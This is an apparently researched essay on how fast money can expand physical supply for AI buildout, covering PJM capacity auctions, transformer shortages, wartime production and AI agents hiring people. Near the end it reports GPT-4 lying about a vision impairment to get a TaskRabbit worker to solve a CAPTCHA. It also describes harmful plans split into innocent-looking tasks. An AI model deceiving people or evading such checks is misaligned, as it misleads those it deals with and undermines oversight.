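If a 10% price rise leads producers to supply 1% more, the elasticity of supply is 0.1. If they supply 20% more, it is 2. Elasticity depends heavily on how long producers have to respond. Within a few months, a transformer maker can add a night shift and a utility can keep an old power plant open. Over several years, they can build factories, lines and new power plants, so the same price rise increases supply much more.

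### How one buyer moves the price

Demand elasticity is the equivalent measure for buyers. It is negative because people buy less when the price rises. Suppose a newcomer wants a quantity equal to a share *s* of a market's current sales, whatever the price, and its purchase raises the price by a percentage *p*. Producers then supply more and existing buyers cut back. Those two amounts together must equal what the newcomer takes:

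s = (supply elasticity × p) + (|demand elasticity| × p)

Rearranging gives the price impact:

p = s ÷ (supply elasticity + |demand elasticity|)

The table uses invented numbers, with a demand elasticity of −0.5 throughout. The last two columns are percentages of the market's original sales.

| Newcomer's share | Supply elasticity | Rise in price | New supply | Taken from other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
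| 20% | 0.1 | 33% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 2 | 8% | 16% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.83% |
| 1% | 2 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

In the first row, the newcomer gets everything it wanted, but new production covers only a sixth of the purchase. The rest comes from other customers, who buy less at the higher price. In the second row, new production covers four-fifths of the purchase.

When supply is tight, a buyer who wants 1% of the market pays only 1.7% extra, which is less than many prices move in an ordinary week. Yet five-sixths of what it buys would otherwise have gone to other customers, the same share as for the large buyer. A small buyer's easy purchase is therefore no evidence that total supply can grow.

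The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes. If both elasticities stay constant as the price rises, the 33% in the first row becomes about 43%. The formula also assumes that the price can rise. When sellers keep their prices steady, as cloud providers often do, some customers get nothing.

A demand elasticity of −0.5 probably overstates how much electricity demand responds to price. Deryugina, MacKay and Reif (2020), in *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand*, compared Illinois towns that switched their residents to cheaper suppliers with similar towns that did not. They estimated an elasticity of about −0.09 in the first six months and −0.27 after two years. If the elasticity is −0.1 instead of −0.5, the 20% buyer in the tight market would at least double the price.

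### What PJM's auctions drew out

PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Northern Virginia, buys future generating capacity at auction and publishes the results. The winners, mostly power plants, promise to be available for a year starting in June. PJM pays them a daily rate per megawatt, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. PJM counts only the output it expects from a plant when the grid is under the most strain, so a solar farm counts for much less than a gas plant of the same size.

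The July 2024 auction set a price of $269.92 per megawatt-day, more than nine times the previous auction's $28.92. Pennsylvania's governor and PJM then agreed on a maximum and a minimum price, and every auction since has closed at the maximum. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, examined the effects of these limits in *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025). The table draws on PJM (2025) and on PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) and *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

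| Auction | Price per megawatt-day | PJM's estimate without the cap | New or upgraded plants bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 2,669 megawatts |
| December 2025 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 774 megawatts |
| July 2026 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 525 megawatts |

The price stayed at more than eleven times its old level, while the new capacity PJM bought fell by 80%. The 525 megawatts of new capacity in the latest auction are about 0.4% of everything PJM bought. PJM bought 3,733 megawatts more in July 2026 than in December, but POWER Magazine attributes most of the increase to changes at existing plants, such as higher ratings for their dependable output and coal units switching to gas.

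A higher price cap would have added very little capacity in PJM's July 2026 auction. When PJM reran the auction without the cap, the price rose 71% and the quantity rose by 77 megawatts, or 0.06%, which implies a supply elasticity below 0.001. The capacity would have cost $13.3 billion more.

The rerun may understate the cap's effect, because it used offers that sellers made under the cap. In December 2025, about 810 megawatts went unsold because their owners wanted more than the cap allowed. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) adds that some owners could earn more in neighboring regions, and that a cap can discourage investment in the long term. PJM has probably lost some capacity because of the cap, but the recorded amounts are small compared with the latest shortfall of 6,831 megawatts.

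The market monitor reran three earlier auctions as if there were no data centers, and *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, reports the results. Data centers raised sellers' revenue by 174% in the July 2024 auction but the quantity bought by only 1.7%. In the next two auctions they raised revenue by 82% and 66%, and quantity by 0.7% and 1.0%. Separating price from quantity gives another estimate of supply elasticity, roughly 0.01 to 0.02, which is a tenth to a fifth of the invented 0.1.

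These elasticities describe what sellers could offer with 10 to 18 months' notice, and nobody can plan and build a large power plant in that time. PJM normally holds its auctions three years ahead, but legal disputes and rule changes had delayed them. Even three years would now be too short for many plants. According to PJM's shortfall report, the wait for turbines and large transformers has grown from 18 months to between three and four years, and the schedule for a typical gas plant has lengthened from 24 months to 44. A new plant due to open by June 2027 probably joined the connection queue between 2015 and 2021, so its developer decided to invest when prices were far lower.

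Since 2020, developers have also canceled about 24 gigawatts of projects that had signed agreements to connect to the grid, including 13.5 gigawatts of gas plants. That is 46 times the new capacity PJM bought in July 2026.

Some of the scarcity may come from PJM's calculations. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that errors in its planning model cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells access to its own reconstruction of the model. If they are right, PJM needs less new capacity than it has calculated, but that doesn't explain why the high price brought so few new plants.

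Everyone on the grid pays for the increase. Data centers account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction came from unbuilt data centers. Raising bills for 67 million people also invites political intervention, which here led to the price cap. Once the price reaches the cap, buyers can't get more supply by bidding higher in the auction.

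### Transformer prices and factory capacity

The venture capital firm a16z estimates that America's capacity to make electrical equipment has fallen 9% since 2019, while prices have risen 69%. Other figures support the claim about prices. BloombergNEF data in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) show that American transformer prices have risen 79%. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* reports that the average price of one large transformer model, which connects power plants to the grid, rose from $1.9 million in 2019 to almost $3 million in 2024.

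The fall in capacity is harder to interpret. The electrical equipment category in the Federal Reserve's index, the standard measure of American manufacturing capacity, also includes household appliances, lighting and batteries, so a closed refrigerator factory would lower it without delaying any data center. Domestic factories meet only about 20% of American demand for transformers, according to ChinaTalk's *Gridlocked*, so most of the relevant capacity is abroad.

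Dividing the 9% fall by the 69% rise would also not give a useful elasticity, because the measure is useful only when buyers' demand causes the price rise. Transformer makers have had to pay more for steel and labor, and higher costs can raise prices and reduce production at the same time.

The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that between 2019 and 2025 demand grew 116% for substation transformers and 274% for the kind used at power plants. Prices alone understate the resulting shortage, because makers have also let their order queues lengthen. BloombergNEF finds that lead times for large transformers have more than doubled since 2019.

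An AI developer can outbid most other customers for this equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that transformers make up 1% of the cost of a data center. If their price triples, the whole project costs only 2% more. A small utility replacing a failed transformer can't spread the increase over a large project, so it may have to wait. Paying more moves the developer up the queue long before it leads anyone to build a new factory.

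### Why producers hold back

Whether a producer expands depends on how long it expects high prices to last, as well as how high they are now. Suppose a transformer factory costs $300 million and runs for 30 years. It earns $60 million a year during a shortage and $10 million a year afterward, and the owner wants a 10% annual return. If the shortage lasts four years after the factory opens, its profits are worth about $253 million today, too little to give the owner that return. If current prices are the same but the shortage lasts seven years, the profits are worth about $338 million and the factory earns more than the owner requires.

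Building a plant because prices are high can go badly, as it did for one producer of polysilicon, the refined silicon in solar panels. A shortage pushed polysilicon's spot price above $400 a kilogram in 2008. That December, the American producer Hemlock Semiconductor announced a $1.2 billion plant in Clarksville, Tennessee. Its rivals expanded too, especially in China, and by the end of 2012 the price had fallen below $20. A trade dispute with China made Hemlock's position worse. In 2014 Hemlock decided to permanently close the plant, which had never started commercial production.

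Polysilicon supply grew in response to the high price, and buyers eventually got all they wanted. But the producers who had expected the 2008 price to last bore much of the cost of the adjustment. Makers of grid equipment also have reason to be cautious. Demand for their products was fairly flat for a decade, and pv magazine reports that some factories ran below capacity and others closed.

PJM's planned emergency purchase shows how quickly a forecast shortage can shrink, which may leave developers who ordered turbines to meet it looking for another customer. Under the plan in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), sellers will bid in March 2027 to fill a gap of about 6,800 megawatts, which PJM will recalculate before the bidding. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that by early November,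 analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads.

The length of a buyer's commitment can matter more than the price. At $325 per megawatt-day, a plant that PJM rates at 1,000 megawatts would receive about $119 million from one auction. PJM puts the cost of a large new plant at $2.5 billion, and the auction guarantees the price for only one year. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that one-year prices alone are not enough to attract new plants. The emergency purchase would offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day. These longer contracts shift the risk of a glut from the producer to the customers, much as take-or-pay contracts do for compute.

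Even producers who want to expand may lack materials or workers. Only one American company makes the special steel used in transformers, and electric car makers compete for a related steel from the same mills. The Next Web also reports a shortage of skilled assemblers.

### Where supply did grow

The quickest response to PJM's high prices came from old power plants. In the year after the July 2024 auction, the owners of 17 generating units with about 1,100 megawatts of capacity canceled plans to retire them. The July 2025 auction also included 2,669 megawatts of new and upgraded capacity, the first increase in four auctions. But an owner can cancel a retirement only once, and the later auctions suggest that owners made the easiest upgrades first.

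Power plant construction has grown much faster in the country as a whole. Developers planned to add 86 gigawatts of generating capacity and storage in 2026, according to federal data in Energy Storage Wire's *Eighty Weeks for a Transformer*. About 99% of it was solar, wind or batteries, which avoid the queue for gas turbines. The total overstates how much this will help, because PJM increasingly expects shortages on winter mornings, when solar panels produce little. The same article reports about $2 billion of investment in new transformer capacity since 2023.

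Data centers show the largest response. Companies added somewhat more than 5 gigawatts worldwide in 2025 and planned 16 for 2026, according to the Sightline Climate estimates used earlier. About 12 gigawatts of the planned capacity were in the United States, according to Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled*. If half of the 16 gigawatts were delayed past 2026, companies would still add about 8 that year, nearly 50% more than in 2025. With a supply elasticity of 0.02, prices would have had to rise more than twentyfold to produce that increase. Developers had started many of these sites years earlier and had long contracts to justify the expense.

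Some of the early growth also came from reusing what other industries had left behind. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes cloud companies taking over power equipment from old steel mills and car factories, and notes that Google's first data center of its own stood across from a former aluminum plant. Such sites are limited, and companies now build more from scratch and compete for the same equipment and skilled workers.

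Supply can also grow quickly at one step and stall at the next. Bazilian and Baker, in *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*, describe two new data centers in Silicon Valley that were finished but idle because the equipment to bring them electricity was unavailable.

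## How fast did such limits give way in wartime?

Supply that hardly responds to price within a year can still grow enormously over several years. American industry did this in the Second World War, when its main customer was a government with nearly unlimited money and the power to give orders. The table shows US output of military aircraft, using figures from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. (Another official count, *Aircraft and Equipment*, differs by about 1%.)

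| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight, million pounds | Growth in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,100 | no figure | no figure |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 25 | no figure |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 90 | 3.7 times |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 315 | 3.5 times |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 759 | 2.4 times |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 1,101 | 1.5 times |

Weight is a better measure of aircraft output than the number of planes because a four-engine bomber takes far more work to build than a training plane. By weight, output rose 45-fold in four years, or about 2.6-fold a year. Sales of AI computing power have grown almost as fast since 2024 without a war, but much of that growth comes from better chips, while the aircraft figures leave out improvements in design.

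### One bomber plant and four shipyards

Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan on 18 April 1941, five weeks after receiving its first contract, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. About 900 people worked day and night to design the tooling, which eventually included more than 30,000 metal dies. The first complete B-24 left the plant in September 1942. In April 1944 Willow Run built 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, or about one an hour, according to the Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

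Ford's Willow Run plant took three years from groundbreaking to reach full output, even in wartime and with one of the world's most experienced manufacturers in charge. Ford had trouble adapting car-making methods to aircraft and started production later than most other airframe makers. Workers had nowhere to live nearby, and in one month the plant hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100. But in 1944 Willow Run alone produced more than half as much airframe weight as all of Germany.

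Shipyards sped up sooner. Sixteen of them built 2,580 standard Liberty ships, which were simple cargo vessels. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) compares the four largest yards using government archives.

| Yard | Days to build first ship | Last ship | Fastest ship | Labor hours, first ship | Last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 273 | 48 | 31 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 |
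| Richmond No. 2, California | 159 | 27 | 7 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 244 | 40 | 28 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 |
| Oregon, Portland | 253 | 25 | 20 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 |

The seven-day ship was a publicity stunt, and Richmond's next fastest ship took 25 days. The first ships took longer to build partly because the yards were unfinished. Calship laid its first keel in May 1941, four months after it began building the yard, and delivered the ship in February 1942.

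### What made the increase possible

Much of the capacity already existed in other industries. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and car companies turned to war work. They built about 346,000 aircraft engines, 43% of the total. They did less well with whole aircraft, more than 70% of which still came from eleven established aircraft companies.

Millions of people also needed work. American unemployment fell from 10.9% in May 1940 to 1.5% in August 1945 (Rockoff, 2025, *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*). The aircraft industry's workforce, including suppliers, grew from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million at the end of 1943. Assembly lines divided skilled jobs into simple ones that new workers could learn quickly. Employers also hired many women and Black workers, whom they had largely excluded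 before.

The government guaranteed to buy the output and paid for many of the factories. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025) reports that by 1944 government-owned plants and equipment added about 50% to the private capital in American manufacturing. The government thus took on much of the risk of a slump, a risk that still makes transformer makers cautious today. Demand did collapse in 1945, and employment at the main aircraft contractors fell from about 1.23 million in July to 500,000 in August.

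Standard designs helped too. All the yards built the same Liberty ship, so they could assemble large sections on the ground and lift them into place. Aircraft were harder to standardize because pilots in the desert and the Arctic needed different equipment. The air force let factories keep making a basic model and sent finished planes to separate modification centers, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak.

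The US government also had to decide who got scarce metals. At first it gave urgent orders a priority rating, and mills were to fill the highest-rated orders first, but it did not limit how many orders could have the top rating. If mills could make 100 tons of aluminum but held top-rated orders for 140, some factories would get their metal and others would stand idle, perhaps because they lacked a single part.

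The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this race with a budget for steel, copper and aluminum in the forms listed in the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942). Fourteen agencies, including the Army and Navy, estimated what their programs needed. The board cut the requests to fit the supply and gave each agency a quarterly allotment to divide among its contractors. In the example, the agencies would have had to cut their plans by 40 tons before anyone placed an order.

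The plan began partial operation in April 1943 and full operation in July, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). By then the fastest growth was over. Aircraft production had reached a rate of 65,000 a year by December 1942, and Field dates the peak of economic mobilization to November 1943. Allotments smoothed the flow of metal late in the expansion, but they can't explain how the expansion started.

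### Where shortages persisted

A shortage of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, held back aircraft makers from 1940 through 1942. Like today's chipmaking machines, these tools came from a small, specialized industry that could not expand easily. A bomber plant in Omaha was due to have all its tools by January 1942 but had only half. The government pooled common types of tools and assigned them to factories, and the aircraft industry was largely equipped by the end of 1942.

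Aluminum then became the main problem. Manufacturers blamed their delays on a lack of metal, while officials at the War Production Board blamed hoarding and bad ordering. Both were probably right, since a factory that expects a shortage has good reason to hoard. The shortage mostly ended after the summer of 1943, and by 1944 the government was cutting aluminum production for fear of a glut.

The pressure for more planes also caused a shortage of spare parts. In the summer of 1941 the Air Corps had to use about a fifth of its new planes for parts. Contractors could report good delivery figures while neglecting the components that kept earlier planes flying.

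The United States needed a new industry to replace its rubber supply after Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90% of its natural rubber. The government paid for plants to make a synthetic substitute based on a material that German chemists had developed in the late 1920s. Output of synthetic rubber rose from a few thousand tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. Meanwhile, saving tires was a main purpose of nationwide gasoline rationing. *Regulating the Flow of Materials*, an official account of wartime controls, dates the decision to ration gasoline nationwide to September 1942.

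### What historians dispute

Economists have long used the Liberty ships as a standard example of learning by doing, in which people work faster because they have done a job before. In 1945 Allan Searle calculated that each doubling of a yard's total output cut the labor needed per ship by 12–24%. Calship fits this pattern. Its 336 Liberty ships amount to about 8.4 doublings, and the fall in labor hours between its first and last ships works out as:

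475,000 ÷ 1,735,000 ≈ 0.27 ≈ 0.857^8.4

Each doubling was therefore associated with a reduction of about 14%. In 1965 Leonard Rapping studied fifteen yards and found that each doubling of past output was associated with 11–34% more production from the same labor and the same number of ways, the berths where workers assemble a hull.

Thompson objects that the number of ways is a poor measure of a yard's equipment. That number hardly changed while the yards kept adding cranes, welding machines and workshops. Calship's first two investments, worth $9.1 million, made up only about a third of what the government eventually approved for the yard. Equipment and past output rose together, so a calculation that leaves out the added equipment overstates the effect of experience.

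Some of the speed also came from sacrificing quality. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some disastrous. Thompson blames poor supervision and bonuses for fast welding, and finds that ships built with less labor were more likely to crack.

Thompson's 1997 draft concludes that almost nothing at Calship remains for learning to explain. The published version, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001), is more cautious. It finds that estimates of learning change when they include the new data on equipment, and that part of the yards' measured productivity gains came from lowering quality. This claim is easier to defend, since managers may have learned from the early ships which cranes to buy. Thompson replies that the big investments followed directly from larger government orders.

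Alexander Field studies manufacturing as a whole. He measures total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labor and capital combined:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labor growth − 0.3 × capital growth

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that productivity fell by 1.4% a year over that period. Between 1941 and 1945 it fell by 5.1% a year, or nearly a fifth in total. It had risen by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. Field attributes the decline to manufacturers switching from familiar goods to unfamiliar ones, and to shortages that repeatedly interrupted their work.

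The wartime figures depend heavily on how one values weapons. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. Bomber prices had not risen if a B-29 was worth three B-24s, but they had risen by half if it was worth only two, and no market existed to settle the question. Field puts more weight on the comparison of 1941 with 1948, when factories mostly made civilian goods, but the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced.

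Overall productivity can fall even while individual factories improve. Boeing's Seattle plant cut the labor in a B-17 from 35,400 hours to 18,600 during 1943. But each new product starts with high costs, and the war forced manufacturers to start many new products at once. If Field is right, the United States got its weapons mainly by adding workers, machines and materials. Rockoff finds this encouraging for other large conversions, such as replacing fossil fuels, because hard work and heavy spending are easier to repeat than a miracle.

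### Vaccines and artillery shells

Covid vaccines went into mass production much faster than wartime aircraft. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, British and American regulators authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December, and manufacturers worldwide had made about 11 billion doses of Covid vaccine by the end of 2021. Governments signed purchase agreements before they knew which vaccines would work. In July 2020, the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million Pfizer doses if regulators allowed their use.

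There were still shortages. Pfizer halved its 2020 target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because it had trouble obtaining raw materials. The US government used its legal powers to give vaccine makers priority for filters and other supplies, which left some makers of other drugs waiting. Contamination at a Baltimore factory ruined about 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses in early 2021. Vaccine production was also physically easier to expand than production of power equipment, because a dose contains a tiny amount of active material and companies could adapt existing drug plants.

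Production of artillery shells has grown more slowly. American factories were making 155-millimeter shells at a rate of about 14,000 a month when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The US Army aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025, but it was making only about 40,000 a month that year and moved the target into 2026. The European Union promised in March 2023 to send Ukraine a million shells within twelve months and delivered about half.

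A shortage of explosives was one cause of the slow growth in shell output. The United States had not made TNT since 1986, and the Army ordered a new plant only in November 2024, with production planned for 2028. Many companies also waited for long contracts before expanding, because orders had dried up after each earlier war. American shell output rose less than threefold in three years, while aircraft output by weight rose about 31-fold between 1940 and 1943. The governments buying shells had plenty of money, but they did not reorganize their economies to make them.

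### What a private buyer could copy

Spending greatly increased production before the government took control of the economy. Aircraft output more than tripled in 1941, when Washington rationed little besides machine tools. A rich private buyer could use some of the same methods, such as signing long purchase contracts, paying for suppliers' factories and reusing old buildings (as xAI did for Colossus).

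But money was not enough to recruit many of the smaller manufacturers. In 1940 and 1941 they often refused aircraft work because they preferred their regular customers, especially car companies. They became much more willing as materials for civilian work grew scarce, and after Pearl Harbor the government cut civilian production so sharply that they had little choice. An AI company can outbid a supplier's other customers, but it can't shut them down, requisition metal or suspend a permit rule.

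No private buyer could match the scale of the wartime effort either. At its peak the war took about 40% of American output, which would be more than $12 trillion a year in today's economy. The government also used rationing and price controls rather than simply bidding against its own citizens. A private buyer trying to take a similar share of the country's steel or labor would drive up the prices it paid.

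Even the government had to wait for complicated products. Six aircraft that manufacturers began designing before 1939 took an average of about four and a quarter years to go from the start of design to the 500th plane. Five later models averaged about three years, but the B-29 still took four.

### Emergency powers in 2025 and 2026

The US government still has some of these powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets it require companies to put certain orders first, and a separate part of the act lets it pay companies to expand. The measures that the Trump administration has announced for power equipment under the act mostly involve payment.

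President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025. In April 2026 he signed five determinations under the Defense Production Act, covering grid equipment, large energy projects, petroleum, coal and natural gas, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) covers the grid and its supply chain. The determinations let the Energy Department offer grants, loans and purchase commitments. They don't directly require companies to do anything, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*.

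President Biden had used the same section of the act for transformers in June 2022, through the White House's *Memorandum on Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303* (2022). Three years later, buyers still waited an average of 128 weeks for a large transformer. A determination permits spending, but Congress has to provide the money and manufacturers have to make the equipment.

On 8 October 2026 the Department of Energy announced that it intended to help pay for more transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia (*Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026). *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the department is also using the Defense Production Act to get more out of the existing grid as an older infrastructure grant runs out. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian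 Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties now use a wartime law to subsidize industries they favor.

The department has given direct orders under a different law, the Federal Power Act. In May 2025, days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, it ordered the plant to stay open, and it has repeatedly renewed the order. During a winter storm in January 2026, it authorized the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centers. Such orders can keep existing machines running or redirect their power, but they don't produce new turbines.

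Emergency powers can also reduce supply. In August 2026 Trump declared an emergency to block some foreign-made equipment from the grid, and manufacturers said they needed clearer rules, especially for software whose country of origin is hard to determine (Walton, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, 2026). The American grid depends heavily on foreign equipment, much of it Chinese (POWER Magazine, *Executive Order 14421*, 2026). A broad ban would therefore lengthen the equipment waits that the April determinations were meant to shorten.

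## How quickly can money hire people to do physical work?

Hiring people is among the fastest ways to turn money into physical action because they already have most of what a job needs. A courier can arrive in half an hour, while a large power transformer takes more than two years. The courier already has hands, a phone, a car and a driving license, and can legally sign for a parcel or rent a van. A buyer who wanted a machine to do the same work would need someone to build it, insure it and get permission to run it on public roads.

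The table gives rough estimates for an American city in late 2026.

| Work | Time to start | Time to finish | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errand, such as carrying a parcel across town | under an hour | 1–3 hours | $15–60 |
| Freelance task, such as photographing a building site | a few hours to 2 days | 1–7 days | $50–1,000 |
| Contract manufacturing run of 500 circuit boards | a few days for a quote | 3–8 weeks | $5,000–50,000 |
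| Construction crew of ten | 3–10 weeks | months | $7,000–10,000 a day |

Higher pay shortens some of these waits more than others. A bigger tip gets a courier sooner, but a factory still has to obtain parts, set up its machines and test the first boards. A construction crew is usually busy on another job and can't start without drawings and permits.

The buyer normally hires a company for the factory run and the construction job. A general contractor brings its own supervisors, insurance and list of reliable electricians, and charges for organizing the work. It also asks for the client's identity and a deposit, much as sellers of computing power do.

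### How deep online labor markets are

Researchers have studied Amazon Mechanical Turk more closely than any other online labor market. People there earn small sums for short computer tasks, so studies of it can measure how fast workers respond but not how long they take to travel. In *Crowds in Two Seconds* (2011), Michael Bernstein and colleagues paid workers a small fee to stay on call and could then assemble a group about two seconds after a request.

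The number of people available at one time is much smaller than the number registered. Amazon used to advertise 500,000 registered workers on Mechanical Turk. Djellel Difallah, Elena Filatova and Panos Ipeirotis estimated the real number in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018), using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If two random samples of 1,000 workers have ten people in common, the whole population is about 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100,000. They also corrected for frequent workers turning up in more samples. They found at least 100,000 workers over the study period, but only about 2,000 active at any moment.

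Paying more attracts few extra workers on Mechanical Turk. Arindrajit Dube and colleagues, in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), measured how much faster workers finished batches of tasks that paid better, after allowing for differences between the tasks. They also reanalyzed five experiments that had set pay at random. Both methods gave a supply elasticity of about 0.1, which means that a buyer who doubles the pay gets only about 7% more work.

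Joshua Angrist, Sydnee Caldwell and Jonathan Hall offered randomly chosen Uber drivers in Boston the chance to keep Uber's share of each fare for a week, and compared their hours with those of other drivers (*Uber vs. Taxi*, 2021). The elasticity was about 1.2, so a 10% raise produced roughly 12% more driving. That is at least 60 times the response of power plants in PJM's auctions.

The studies measure different things. Dube and colleagues looked at one employer's offer, which many workers may never have seen among thousands of listings. Each Boston driver got a message about a raise for work they already knew how to do. A buyer of physical errands who uses a large, established app is probably closer to the Boston case, but only until everyone nearby with a car and spare time is already working.

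### AI agents as employers

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people through the same kind of software connection that agents use for other online tools. The buyer, who can be an agent or a person, posts a task, a price and the proof of completion required. The site holds the payment in escrow until the buyer approves the work.

Two weeks after the launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 of its public listings on 20 February. The listings had room for 12,049 workers, at a median price of $25 each, though a few mass requests for social media follows accounted for many of the places. In a table, they report that 0.8% of the places were filled, or about 100, but elsewhere they count 295, which would be 2.4%. Either way, the site had more than 1,800 registered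 workers for every filled place.

A worker who completes a task may still go unpaid. One of the two researchers applied for a small job, did it and sent proof, but the buyer never accepted the application or paid. Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered to work for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

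RentAHuman seems to be short of serious buyers, since the median listing in February drew 29 applications. But having many applicants doesn't guarantee that a job gets done. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 parcel pickup that drew 30 applicants and was still not done.

Registrations on RentAHuman have also nearly stopped growing. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported 776,000 in July, and the site's home page showed about 787,000 profiles in December. That is roughly one for every 10,000 people in the world. If they were spread evenly, a city of 200,000 would have about 20, many of them inactive.

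It is unclear how many of the buyers are AI agents. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, said in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the site's listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks from late May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Just under half required physical action. Labels on the sites attributed 676 of the tasks to humans and 72 to agents or bots. In February, a third of listings had arrived through the software connections meant for agents, but people can use those too. Neither measure shows whether an agent chose the task itself or a person told it what to post.

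The home page doesn't show how many tasks have been completed, and the individual cases reporters have confirmed are small. In October the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying an AI had hired them, but Weiler had arranged it himself. Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo claims revenue of $20,000 a month after two weeks, or 4 cents a month for each of the 500,000 users the site had by then.

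Rival sites are nearly empty. In August, YeckehZaare found no open listings on one and four on another. But an agent with a way to pay can use ordinary errand and freelance sites. In a safety test OpenAI described in 2023, its model GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Human testers operated the website for the model. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

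### Checking work done out of sight

A buyer who isn't present has to rely on evidence from the worker. In YeckehZaare's sample, buyers asked for a photo in 37% of tasks, a video in 27% and proof of identity in 31%. A worker can reuse an old photo or generate a false one with AI. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, treats checking such evidence without invasive surveillance as an open problem. A photo also can't show every fault. A loose electrical connection can look the same as a tight one until it overheats, so builders pay for tests and inspections.

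Errors multiply when a job depends on many strangers. Suppose ten people each have to complete one step, and each has a 90% chance of doing it properly. The whole job then succeeds only 35% of the time:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

If the buyer hires two people for each step and only one of them needs to succeed, the chance that a step fails drops to 1%, and the job succeeds about 90% of the time. This doubles the cost of labor and works only for steps that two people can attempt independently. It suits delivering a document, since two couriers can each carry a copy, but not pouring a foundation.

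Workers can also refuse a suspicious job or report it. If each had a 2% chance of going to the police, an invented figure, the chance of at least one report would be 18% with ten workers and 87% with a hundred. Real workers may be less vigilant. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings that plainly involved fraud, some of which drew dozens of applications. A buyer can also divide a harmful plan into steps that look innocent separately, so the survey calls for filters that consider combinations of tasks. But hiding the plan's purpose makes coordination harder, because workers who don't know it can't notice that a step has gone wrong.

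No legal system recognizes an AI agent as a person, according to JURIST, so an agent can make an enforceable contract only on behalf of a human or a company. This hardly matters for an errand, as long as the worker is paid. It matters more for construction, where officials want a named owner on the permit. American states or cities also generally require licensed electricians to do or supervise commercial wiring.

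### The shortage of electricians

A large data center campus can need several thousand construction workers at its peak, many of them electricians. Few towns have that many available, so unions and contractors bring in travelers, workers who follow big projects around the country. This leaves fewer electricians elsewhere. The Pitch's *Kansas City data centers and AI flip the script on job security* reports that one union branch, with about 3,700 local members, all employed, had another 1,200 travelers in the city at peak demand.

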